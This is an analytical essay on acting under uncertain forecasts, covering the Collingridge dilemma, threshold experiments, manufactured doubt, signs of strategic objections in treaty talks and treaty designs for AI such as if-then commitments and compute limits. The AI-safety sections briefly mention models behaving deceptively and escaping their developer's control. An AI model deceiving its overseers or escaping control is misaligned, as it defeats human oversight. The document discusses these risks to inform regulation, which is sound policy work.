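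A technology becomes harder to control as people build other things around it. Collingridge thought the problem was worst for projects that take years to build, come in large units and need specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations. Competition between companies or countries makes it worse, because competitors concentrate on improving the technology they already have and stop looking at alternatives. Waiting years for a better forecast can therefore also make it harder to act on that forecast.

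Collingridge's solution was to choose technologies and policies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, and to keep several options available. When nobody knew what a correction would cost, he preferred the option with low fixed costs. For regulation, this advice favours a modest rule that governments can easily change over either a ban or no rule.

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge did not explain who counts as affected by a technology or how those people could gain influence over it. But he wanted competing groups to share power over its development, each with a veto. The consensus rule in treaty talks gives states a veto over the regulation but not over the technology, which can keep spreading while the talks are stalled.

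The dilemma describes a tendency with exceptions. CFCs were in ordinary refrigerators and air conditioners long before 1987, but governments still phased them out.

### A worked example

Suppose a rule costs 10 and prevents a harm of 100. There is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and a study will settle the matter in two years. Let q be the chance that a real danger strikes before the study is finished.

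Acting now costs 10 whether or not the danger is real. Waiting costs nothing if the danger turns out to be imaginary. If it is real, waiting costs 100 when the danger strikes first and 10 when governments adopt the rule in time. The average cost of waiting is therefore:

0.2 × [100q + 10(1 − q)] = 18q + 2

This is less than 10 only if q is below 8/18, or about 44%. A government that expects the danger to develop slowly should wait, even though the harm is ten times the cost of the rule.

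If governments can repeal an unneeded rule after two years, at a total cost of 4, acting now costs 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 on average. Waiting is then better only if q is below about 18%.

| Chance that a real danger strikes first | Cost of waiting | Cost of a permanent rule now | Cost of a repealable rule now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 30% | 7.4 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 11 | 10 | 5.2 |

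The example assumes that the study finishes on time and gets the right answer, that the rule would cost no more in two years than today, and that a cost in two years counts as much as a cost now. Collingridge would have questioned the assumption that the rule's cost won't rise. Three other assumptions affect the result even more.

- *The rule works.* If it prevented only half the harm, a permanent rule would cost 20 on average, counting the remaining harm, and waiting would cost 12 + 8q, which is never more than 20. The American claim in 2001 that biological weapons inspections would miss cheating was therefore a relevant objection, if it was true.
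- *Everyone accepts the 20%.* A government that puts the chance of a real danger at 50% should wait only if q is below about 11%. One that puts it at 5% should wait whatever q is. Two honest governments can read the same evidence and disagree about whether to act.
- *Governments adopt the rule once the study confirms the danger.* If there is only an even chance that they will, waiting costs 11 + 9q. That is more than the 10 for acting now, even if the danger never strikes early.

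In talks that run on consensus, the weakest assumption is that governments could adopt the rule if the study supported it. If one state would block the rule whatever the study found, most of the reason for waiting disappears, because the other governments could not act on the findings.

### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Better forecasts might also make it easier for governments to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for a common pot, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the pot fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Players first announced a non-binding group target and personal pledge, then all bought their chips at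 the same time.

Ten groups knew the threshold was 150 chips, and eight of them avoided the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, one player bought far fewer chips than promised. Another ten groups knew the threshold but not the exact loss, only that it would be between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided it.

In the other two versions of the game, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel set it after everyone had paid. Of these 20 groups, 16 bought so few chips that they were certain to lose. The other four had at least an 80% chance of losing, and all four lost. The average pot was about 80 chips, roughly half the average in the games with a known threshold.

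The collapse results from the chip prices. If the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a player who holds back the five expensive ones saves €5 but causes a loss of €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the ordinary return of €0.05, the buyer gets back only €0.20 from an expensive chip that costs €1. The group as a whole gets €2 from that chip, so everyone would be better off if everyone bought more.

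In a follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the size of the range. They calculated that cooperation could hold only if the range was narrower than the loss divided by the net price of an expensive chip:

15 ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

The results fit the prediction well.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
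|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The figures in the top and bottom rows match the 2012 figures, so they probably come from the same groups and should not count as a second confirmation. In the 145–155 game, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it.

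Narrowing the forecast range from 100 chips to 30 did not save any group. If governments behave like these players, the prospect of modest scientific progress is a poor reason to postpone a treaty. A state that wanted to prevent cooperation could then do so by keeping the location of a dangerous threshold in doubt, without denying that the threshold exists.

Real governments meet repeatedly, and their information changes between meetings. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people in Australia play in groups of six over ten rounds. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a better forecast. To compare the groups, the researchers counted how many had paid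 in at least $120:

- 90% of the groups that knew the threshold;
- 30% of those that stayed uncertain;
- 40% of those told halfway through that it was between $84 and $156;
- 70% of those told halfway through that it was between $108 and $132.

The most precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. But with only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 70% and 30% could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with that warning paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although that was only $22 per player.

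The experiments do not show how states would behave. Most of the players were probably students, they risked only small sums of the researchers' money, and the instructions in Magdeburg did not mention the climate. A diplomat follows instructions from a government that has to satisfy voters, companies and an army. The players also had equal wealth and faced the same loss, unlike an oil exporter and a small island state. They all knew and accepted the range, and nobody could profit from disputing the forecast. The experiments are better evidence for a narrower claim, that uncertainty about a threshold can destroy cooperation even among people who agree about the danger and want to avoid it.

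### How true results can mislead

Waiting is useful only if governments learn from it, and a company can hinder that learning without faking results. In 1954 American tobacco companies sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this tactic mathematically.

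In medical terms, the model works like this. An old treatment succeeds half the time. A new one succeeds 55% of the time, but scientists know only that its success rate is either 55% or 45%. Those who favour the new treatment test it, share their results and adjust their confidence. Officials do no tests. They start out sceptical and hear from some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who sees every study and passes on only those in which the new treatment did badly. Officials adjust their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

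new odds = old odds × (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^(successes − failures)

Suppose twenty scientists each test a new treatment on ten patients, and it succeeds for 110 of the 200. By chance, about a quarter of such studies will have fewer than five successes, so five of them might contain only 17 successes among 50 patients. An official who starts out 25% confident in the treatment and sees all twenty studies should become about 95% confident. One who sees only the five bad studies should drop to about 1%, although every result is genuine.

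The officials in the model also hear from scientists directly. In many simulations, the scientists became more than 99% sure that the new treatment was better while the officials became almost certain that it was worse. Officials were harder to mislead when they listened to more scientists, when the new treatment was much better than the old one, and when the studies were large. With 1,000 patients per study, fewer than one study in a thousand would suggest that the new treatment was worse. But adding scientists could make officials easier to mislead if they still listened to the same number, because the propagandist then had more misleading studies to choose from.

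In simulations where the propagandist had the stronger influence, a longer scientific debate left officials further from the truth. This is a serious problem for the argument from option value, which assumes that a government will know more after waiting.

A company can also pay for its own studies and publish only the convenient ones. With enough money to treat 1,000 patients, it could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the roughly 450 in which the treatment failed. Weatherall and colleagues found that passing on other people's results was often more effective, as well as cheaper and harder to detect. The tobacco industry also supported a scientist whose sound research linked asbestos to lung cancer, which helped draw attention away from cigarettes.

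The model cannot show that selective reporting delayed tobacco regulation. Weatherall and colleagues rely on historical records for that. The officials in the model also take each result at face value and do not ask who sent it. Still, the model suggests some defences against selective reporting. Officials can consult more scientists, and governments can pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or have scientists combine small studies before publishing.

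*Manufacturing doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2018) models a government that follows its citizens' beliefs while an industry pays for reassuring reports. In the model, such a government may even fund research because the results could help companies falsely reassure citizens. Bramoullé and Orset conclude that an independent research agency would limit the damage.

People can also distort the evidence without meaning to. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one study from each side in every round. Officials still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist picked two studies at random. A one-sided or artificially balanced selection of true results is therefore weak evidence that whoever chose them wanted to cause delay.

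## How to tell sincere doubt from a delaying tactic

Negotiators need to know whether a doubt is sincere because this tells them whether answering it could change the objector's position. They seldom see a diplomat's instructions or a company's private forecasts, so they usually have to judge sincerity by how the objector behaves.

The table compares the main disputes. Each delay runs from an early objection or the start of the talks to the outcome or December 2026. These figures are upper limits on the delay the disputes caused, because other obstacles caused part of every delay.

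| Case | What was disputed | Who disputed it | Decision rule | Strongest evidence about motive | Length of delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Size of the ozone loss | DuPont and other producers | Large majority could tighten limits | DuPont changed sides when both the evidence and its commercial interest favoured it | 12 years, 1975–1987 | Binding limits, then a phase-out |
| Warming, companies | Whether humans were warming the planet | Exxon, Global Climate Coalition | US ratification | Internal forecasts and strategy memos | 13 years, 1988–2001 | United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol |
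| Warming, governments | Human influence, then the cost of cuts | Saudi Arabia and allies | Consensus | They blocked technical studies | 28 years, 1995–2023 | Treaties adopted, some findings weakened |
| IPCC calendar | When reports should appear | India, Kenya, Russia, Saudi Arabia and others | Consensus | Mixed: Saudi record of obstruction, real staff shortages elsewhere | Nearly 3 years, since 2024 | Partial budget, no schedule |
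| Biological weapons | Whether inspections would work and protect secrets | United States, drug companies | Consensus | Obvious commercial and military interests | 25 years, since 2001 | No inspection system |
| Gene drives | Whether anyone could predict the ecological effects | Campaign groups seeking a moratorium | Conference of the parties | Little on the campaigners; emails show that their opponents coordinated posts | 2 years, 2016–2018 | Case-by-case assessment |
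| Cyber norms | Terms, and how existing law applies | Russia, Cuba, Western governments | Consensus | Positions did not change after states agreed on the threat | 28 years, since 1998 | Voluntary norms, no treaty |
| Autonomous weapons | Whether they existed, what they were, whether law was adequate | Russia, United States | Consensus | Russia's objections changed but its refusal did not | 13 years, since 2013 | Two more years of work |
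| California's SB 1047 | Whether catastrophic harm was likely | Companies, investors, members of Congress | Governor's veto | Anthropic softened after amendments; Newsom later signed a lighter law | 1 year, 2024–2025 | Lighter law |
| UN panel on AI | The UN's authority, not AI's capabilities | United States | Majority vote | Openly stated distrust of global governance | None | Panel appointed |

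### What sincere doubt predicts

Outsiders can rarely resolve a doubt and see whether the objector's position changes, but they can check for other signs of sincerity. A company that sincerely doubts a forecast of harm should doubt it in private too. Its position should soften when someone answers its objection. It should be able to say what evidence would be enough, and want that evidence gathered. It should also be about as cautious with forecasts that suit it as with those that don't.

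Conduct that breaks one of these expectations is a sign of strategic doubt. Every sign also has innocent explanations.

### Private forecasts that differ from public ones

Exxon is a clear case of doubt used as a delaying tactic, because its executives publicly dismissed climate models while its own scientists' models forecast warming. The tobacco industry left an even plainer record. Elliott's *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments* quotes the line "doubt is our product" from an internal industry memo.

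A company's public doubts can contradict its internal forecasts for innocent reasons. The forecaster and the public speaker may be different people who disagree, or a large company may have several internal forecasts and a critic may quote the most alarming one. Neither explanation fits Exxon well, because many managers had received its scientists' forecasts and a memo established doubt as the company's public message. DuPont's public position did follow its internal forecasts, at least in 1986, when the company changed its position soon after its scientists forecast serious ozone losses.

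### Objections that change when someone answers them

As evidence of human influence on the climate grew, Saudi delegates shifted their objections towards the cost of cutting emissions but kept resisting the cuts. An honest government may also have several reasons for its position and drop the one that fails, so whether the position changes is more useful evidence than whether the argument does. Anthropic, for example, softened its position on SB 1047 after legislators amended the bill.

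Opponents may also repeat an objection after someone has answered it. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, describe the attacks on the "hockey stick" graph, which shows northern hemisphere temperatures rising steeply in the late twentieth century after centuries of smaller changes. In 2003 two critics said its data were bad, but they had used an incorrect version of the data. In 2005 they blamed a statistical choice, but their own method had thrown out the pattern that showed the warming. Congressman Joe Barton then commissioned a report that repeated their conclusions uncritically, and called hearings based on it. Someone who repeats an old objection may simply not have heard the answer, but that seems unlikely in Barton's case, because he had demanded the scientists' data and records.

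### Standards of proof that nobody can meet

Failing to specify what evidence would settle a dispute is, by itself, only weak evidence of strategic doubt. DuPont's 1975 pledge on CFCs left the company to decide what evidence would be enough. But sincere doubters may also find it hard to name a threshold, and a diplomat who names one gives up room to bargain. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 also set no clear threshold, yet he signed a lighter law after his experts reported.

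A precise standard can be worse than a vague one if it makes an unwelcome result nearly impossible. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, gives the example of corn that scientists had modified to produce a toxin against root worms. In one experiment, almost all the ladybugs that ate the corn were dead after eight days. In the next, the industry's researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe for ladybugs.

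Biddle and Leuschner report a similar problem in research on bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles human estrogen. Low doses had harmful effects in 90% of government-funded studies and in none of the industry-funded ones. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to estrogen.

It is useful to ask whether a proposed standard of evidence would detect the harm if the harm were real. In 1981, CFC producers demanded a visible ozone trend, a standard that by their own published estimate would not have detected real harm.

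### Opposition to gathering the evidence

Saudi Arabia blocked workshops and technical studies on emissions from aircraft and ships. A government might have better reasons to oppose a study. The study might duplicate other work, assume its own conclusion or expose secrets, as the United States feared biological weapons inspections would.

Funding research is weak evidence of sincerity. CFC producers spent millions of dollars on studies while asking Congress to wait for the results. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much regulation, offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the IPCC's fourth assessment. Biddle and Leuschner object to the offer, but not because it sought a particular result, since scientists often do that too. It matters more whether the funder would publish and accept an unwelcome result.

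### Stricter proof for harms than for benefits

The R Street Institute and its allies accepted weaker evidence of economic damage from SB 1047 than of catastrophe from AI, though economic costs are easier to predict.

A stricter standard can also reflect an honest disagreement about which mistake is worse. If F is the cost of regulating a harmless technology and M is the cost of failing to regulate a dangerous one, acting is better on average when the probability of danger is above:

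F ÷ (F + M)

Someone who thinks missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as regulating needlessly should act when the probability of danger is above 10%, while someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should wait for 50%. Miller similarly argues that the usual 5% significance test presumes a substance is safe until researchers show otherwise, and that a society may legitimately relax or reverse that burden of proof.

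Demanding more proof for one side than the other is probably the least reliable of the signs, because supporters of regulation do it too. Campaigners against gene drives wanted strong proof that a release would be safe but asked for much less proof that it might do harm.

### Russia's papers on autonomous weapons

Russia's conduct in the autonomous weapons talks is hard to judge because it shows some of the signs of a delaying tactic clearly and others only in part. The clearest sign is that Russia kept changing its objections but still refused to negotiate, even after it had accepted a definition. Nobody outside the Russian government has published its private forecasts.

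In 2018 the Russian Federation listed what a good definition would need, but it did not say that such a definition would lead it to accept new rules. It asked for "the maximum number of experts" to take part in the work, as a sincere doubter would. But it also wanted to exclude drones and existing automated systems from the discussion, although they were the best available evidence about autonomy in combat.

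The same paper called the talks "speculative", yet it used experience with existing systems to predict that greater autonomy could spare civilians. If that experience is good evidence of future benefits, it should also be good evidence of future harms.

Russia sometimes gave other reasons openly. Its 2018 paper described the "ultimate goal" of the talks as exploring how to use these weapons "in a most adequate manner in future", while keeping a due level of human control. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) says Russia voted against a UN resolution on the weapons because the text pursued "an unacceptable goal".

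The lack of samples and definitions was very likely not what kept Russia from accepting a treaty. Russia likely raised it partly to cause delay, though this is less certain. Defense One (2017) called Russia's first paper "a lawyerly attempt to undermine any progress toward a ban", which is plausible, but Russia's conduct can't prove it. There is too little evidence to say whether Russian officials believed their own objections. Governments did disagree about definitions, and Russia may sincerely think existing law is enough.

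### Why companies leave better evidence than states

Evidence of motive is easier to get from companies than from governments. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over internal memos. Employees leak others, as happened with the American Petroleum Institute's 1998 plan, and companies that leave a coalition may talk about it. Governments can classify their instructions to diplomats, and foreign courts can seldom make them disclose anything. Some governments even object to naming countries in the IPCC's official reports of its meetings.

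Company files sometimes expose governments as well. De Pryck and colleagues note that the Global Climate Coalition was caught giving text to oil-exporting states.

Leaks from closed talks usually show what a government did but not why, as with the leak about the September 2026 text on autonomous weapons. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a summary by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that a 2023 Pentagon directive contained several safeguards similar to those that American and Russian diplomats had removed. American diplomats may have wanted to avoid an international commitment to rules their own forces already followed, or they may have expected the directive to change, since officials were revising it.

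Companies can look more dishonest than states because their internal records are easier to obtain. The lack of an incriminating memo is weak evidence of a government's sincerity if nobody could have obtained one. Companies may also learn to write less down, and Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that would encourage this.

### Would a state with a veto have blocked the rule anyway?

If a state has already decided to use its veto, the dispute over forecasts may be only a pretext. The autonomous weapons talks support this objection. On the day the November conference opened, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the US and Russia looked set to oppose binding negotiations. Later that week, Løvold heard that the Russian delegation had no instructions to agree to any.

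A state that openly vetoes an agreement can be blamed for its failure, which makes the veto less useful. Saudi Arabia could object to any decision in the climate talks, yet governments still adopted the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. De Pryck and colleagues cite research that oil exporters joined Kyoto only once it was certain to take effect, so that they could influence how governments carried it out. Disputing the science let these states weaken texts they could not easily block.

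Doubt also matters more when no single state can decide the result. The petroleum institute's group had no veto over the Kyoto Protocol, so it set out to persuade the American public.

The objection therefore mostly holds for a government with a veto and a fixed position, but rarely for governments or voters who are still undecided. Some governments that want a later IPCC schedule may accept an earlier one if they get help with the reviews. Negotiators would lose the chance to reach such an agreement if they treated every objection to the earlier schedule as a pretext.

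### The risk of accusing opponents of bad faith

Even a fairly good test for strategic objections would produce many false accusations. Suppose 20 of 100 objections are strategic, and the test flags 80% of those but also 20% of the sincere ones. Critics who relied on it would accuse 16 strategic objectors and 16 sincere ones, so half of their accusations would be false.

A financial stake is an unreliable sign of bad faith. Furman points out in *The Fight against Doubt*, a review of the book of that name, that excluding everyone with a stake would rule out a leading defender of vaccines and a former IPCC chairman who had invested in alternative energy. Biddle and Leuschner think motives are too hard to establish to be a practical test. Le Bihan and Amadi (2017), in *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, argue that a hidden agenda is neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to do damage,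 and they put more weight on skewed research that reaches a wide audience. Negotiators still have some reason to care about motive, because it affects whether answering a doubt can win a vote.

The effects of accusations on mainstream scientists are better documented than those on sceptics. In June 2005 Barton wrote to the scientists who produced the hockey stick graph, demanding funding records, computer code and details of their work for the IPCC. Michael Mann, the lead author, called responding "a major time sink". Other climate scientists said they had made weaker claims to avoid attack. Biddle and Leuschner suggest that this may help explain why IPCC reports have underestimated sea level rise, though they say the link needs more research.

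Elliott cites commentators who think journalists accepted a supposed consensus on the origins of COVID too readily and missed its weaknesses. Elliott thinks the journalists were probably reacting to earlier criticism that they had given climate sceptics too much room. Sceptical experts might become cautious in the same way if others called their doubts obstruction. This would do even more harm in an assessment body such as the UN's AI panel, which has to report disagreement among its members. Governments could not rely on the panel's "broad consensus" if members were afraid to disagree.

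Philosophers disagree about whether to target dissent as an obstacle to policy. De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2014), in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, call doing so "misguided and dangerous". Nash, in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science*, replies that leaving dissent alone can be dangerous too, so targeting it is sometimes the best option. In a later book, reviewed by Furman, de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that false dissent does little harm where people trust scientists. Their example of distrust is Thabo Mbeki, the South African president, who distrusted mainstream AIDS research and turned to dissenters. Furman reports that this led to 330,000 avoidable deaths. But trust takes years to build, as Elliott points out, and a conference has only days to decide.

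Critics can avoid some of these risks by describing a government's conduct rather than its motives. For example, a delegate can say that a government has raised three different objections in nine years and has never said what would satisfy it. A sincere government can respond by naming its conditions.

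## Treaty rules that do not need an agreed forecast

Governments can agree on how they will respond to a dangerous AI model without agreeing on when, or whether, anyone will build one. Drafters can write such a rule in several ways, and negotiators have already used most of them for weapons, chemicals or ships. Each design avoids at least one of the disputes that stall treaties, but usually creates a new one.

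### Triggers and "if-then commitments"

A trigger is a measurable condition, agreed in advance, that brings a duty into force. In AI policy, it usually takes the form of an if-then commitment, which requires a developer to have certain safeguards in place if its model has a certain capability, and to hold the model back until those safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) argues that people with opposite forecasts can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects the capability next year expects to get safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little more than tests.

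The primer's main example is a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the threshold if it gives the novice a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. Its developer must then stop users from getting the advice and stop terrorists from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. Nobody can run the exact experiment, because it would mean releasing a weapon. Testers can use harmless substitutes in a laboratory, or written questions, which are cheaper but less informative. The primer therefore suggests a buffer, so that the duty begins when a model seems to be approaching the threshold.

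Anthropic published the first company policy based on if-then commitments in September 2023. At the Seoul summit the following May, sixteen companies promised to set risk limits and, in the extreme, not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the company frameworks that followed and the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a wider campaign for verifiable limits. Amazon, for example, says it will not publicly deploy a model that crosses its thresholds for weapons, hacking or automated AI research without appropriate safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If-then commitments also appealed to people who wanted policy to rest on stronger evidence. The news site Transformer reported that a 2024 paper on evidence-based AI policy proposed a "blueprint" of conditions and responses that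 closely resembled these commitments.

After two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reported that capability levels set in advance had been "far more ambiguous" in practice than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

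In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could bring very burdensome duties or a pause. The company also argued that pausing alone would only let less careful competitors take the lead. Karnofsky, who had written the primer, led the revision. A critical commentator, thezvi, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now relied on "reasonable-to-us arguments" instead of hard commitments.

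Anthropic's experience supports putting triggers into a treaty, which would bind its competitors too. It also suggests that the company paying for the safeguards should not decide whether its own model has reached a trigger.

People may also explain away a trigger once a model meets it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, imagines the triggers people would have written in 2020, such as a model that behaves deceptively. It argues that models have since met or nearly met them, and calls for a pause. This argument is easier to make in hindsight, because nobody had signed those commitments, but the argument is a good reason to make a treaty duty start automatically.

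### Limits on computing power

A developer learns what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a forum post, proposed a plan based on if-then commitments, and a critic asked whether countries were supposed to "race to the brink" and hope they could stop there. Several treaty proposals therefore base their rules on computing power, which inspectors can estimate before training starts.

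*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that government AI safety institutes test any model whose training exceeds a threshold number of computing operations. The tests would take place during development, and states would have to pause the work if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. The institutes would also set and revise the threshold. In the proposals the paper reviews, regulation starts at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range, so states that agree to count operations would still have a great deal to negotiate.

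In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty that would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval above 10^22. They would have preferred to limit capabilities, but they limit operations instead because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their precedent is a 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left less room for interpretation than a ban on "large" tests would have.

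The draft also limits unmonitored groups of chips to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s. At a realistic speed of about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, such a group needs roughly a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24:

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 years

Someone could therefore break the ban in secret, but only very slowly, at least until chips or training methods improve.

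A computing limit depends more on a forecast than a capability trigger does. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, developers had already trained dozens of models above 10^24 operations, so the ban would have cost companies a great deal from the start. A government that doubts the danger has no reason to accept that cost. Computing limits also go out of date, so Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to allow for replacing the metric as well as the threshold.

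Governments may also disagree about when to lift a limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. Ideally, a limit would end once AI had become safe enough, but that is hard to verify. An expiry date is easy to verify, but it would not depend on whether AI was safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new expert organisation would set the conditions. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, a period chosen because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken about that long.

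### Definitions by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and held in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention treats microbes and toxins in much the same way. The chemical treaty's lists determine which substances governments must declare and inspectors must check, but the ban also covers chemicals that are not listed. For example, it already covered the nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in 2018, which was not on the lists. Members added agents of its type the following year.

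Negotiators can ban making chemicals for use as weapons without predicting what chemists will invent. An AI treaty could similarly forbid anyone to build or adapt an AI system to help make biological weapons, whatever the system's size or design.

A rule based on intent works less well for a general-purpose model, which can help both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist. It also misses unintended harm, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues presumes intent. Anyone who trains a model beyond its limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors then have to count training operations rather than judge the developer's intent, though the rule will treat some harmless projects as violations.

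### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995 the members of the CCW agreed by consensus to ban blinding laser weapons. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) says this was the first time since 1868 that governments had banned a weapon before anyone used it in battle. Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the Red Cross, which campaigned for the ban.

The ban on blinding laser weapons also began with a timeline dispute. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked governments to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few interested states objected, and most others paid little attention because they thought such weapons were science fiction. The Red Cross then held four meetings of experts on the technology, the injuries and the law. Some officials had expected such weapons only in the distant future, if ever, but in the spring of 1995 a Chinese company advertised a "Portable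 Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a leaflet that described injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major application. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind someone a kilometre away.

In January 1995 the United States was the only delegation to oppose a protocol on blinding lasers. A report by Human Rights Watch and letters from members of Congress led the Pentagon to review its position. On 1 September, three weeks before the Vienna conference, it renounced lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, called this a "stunning reversal" of a 22-year-old policy. China, whose position had been uncertain, said at the first session that it was ready to negotiate.

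The Pentagon could accept the ban on blinding laser weapons because it was narrow. The protocol still allowed the lasers that armies depended on to measure distances and guide bombs, even if those lasers blinded someone by accident. Stop Killer Robots (2014) reports that Sweden and others agreed to limit the ban to weapons aimed at people, which helped win over many of the major military powers. A forecast also helped. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, experts expected the weapons to cost about as much as rifles and to spread quickly, so rich countries would not keep their advantage for long.

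Delegates still disagreed about what "specifically designed" meant. The Americans thought it included weapons with blinding as only one of their functions, the French thought it meant "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". The Red Cross urged them to put the intended meaning into the text, so the protocol covers lasers designed to blind as their only combat function or as one of several. Delegates settled this in a few half-day sessions because the states that cared most wanted an agreement.

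The protocol on blinding laser weapons bans only their use and transfer. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The protocol allows lasers to be used against optical equipment, although a beam aimed at a pair of binoculars will blind whoever is looking through them. Doswald-Beck argues that the exception cannot excuse blinding that person.

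The conference failed to finish its second task, strengthening the rules on landmines, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. The procedure was the same as for lasers, but many armies already owned mines and planned to use them. Autonomous weapons resemble mines more than lasers in this respect. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that they are also a broad class, but thinks their revolutionary effect on war strengthens the case for a ban. That effect also makes large armies less willing to give them up. In an early round of the talks, Goose pointed out in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* that the proposal to ban lasers had faced much stronger opposition at first, and wrongly predicted a ban on autonomous weapons within a few years.

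An early AI ban would have the best chance if it covered a single use that no powerful state depends on. For example, governments could ban AI systems from ordering a nuclear launch. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a treaty would not require either country to accept a new forecast.

### Rules that take effect unless states object

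In shipping law, governments can update technical rules without waiting for each state to consent. Amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. Governments adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none came into force because too few governments formally accepted them. Many of the others had probably just not got round to accepting them.

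The 1974 convention reversed the default through what lawyers call tacit acceptance. An amendment to most of the technical rules now takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object to it. In a treaty with 128 parties, blocking a change by number alone would take 43 objections, compared with one under consensus. The ozone treaty's adjustment procedure also prevents a single state from vetoing a change, but it requires a majority to support the change, whereas tacit acceptance requires opponents to organise against it.

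An AI treaty could revise its tests and thresholds by tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect unless enough governments object by a deadline. A government that thought a new test was premature would have to persuade a third of the others to object in time. But it would be a mistake to count objections by share of the world's AI computing power, as shipping treaties do by tonnage, because the United States could probably then block any change by itself.

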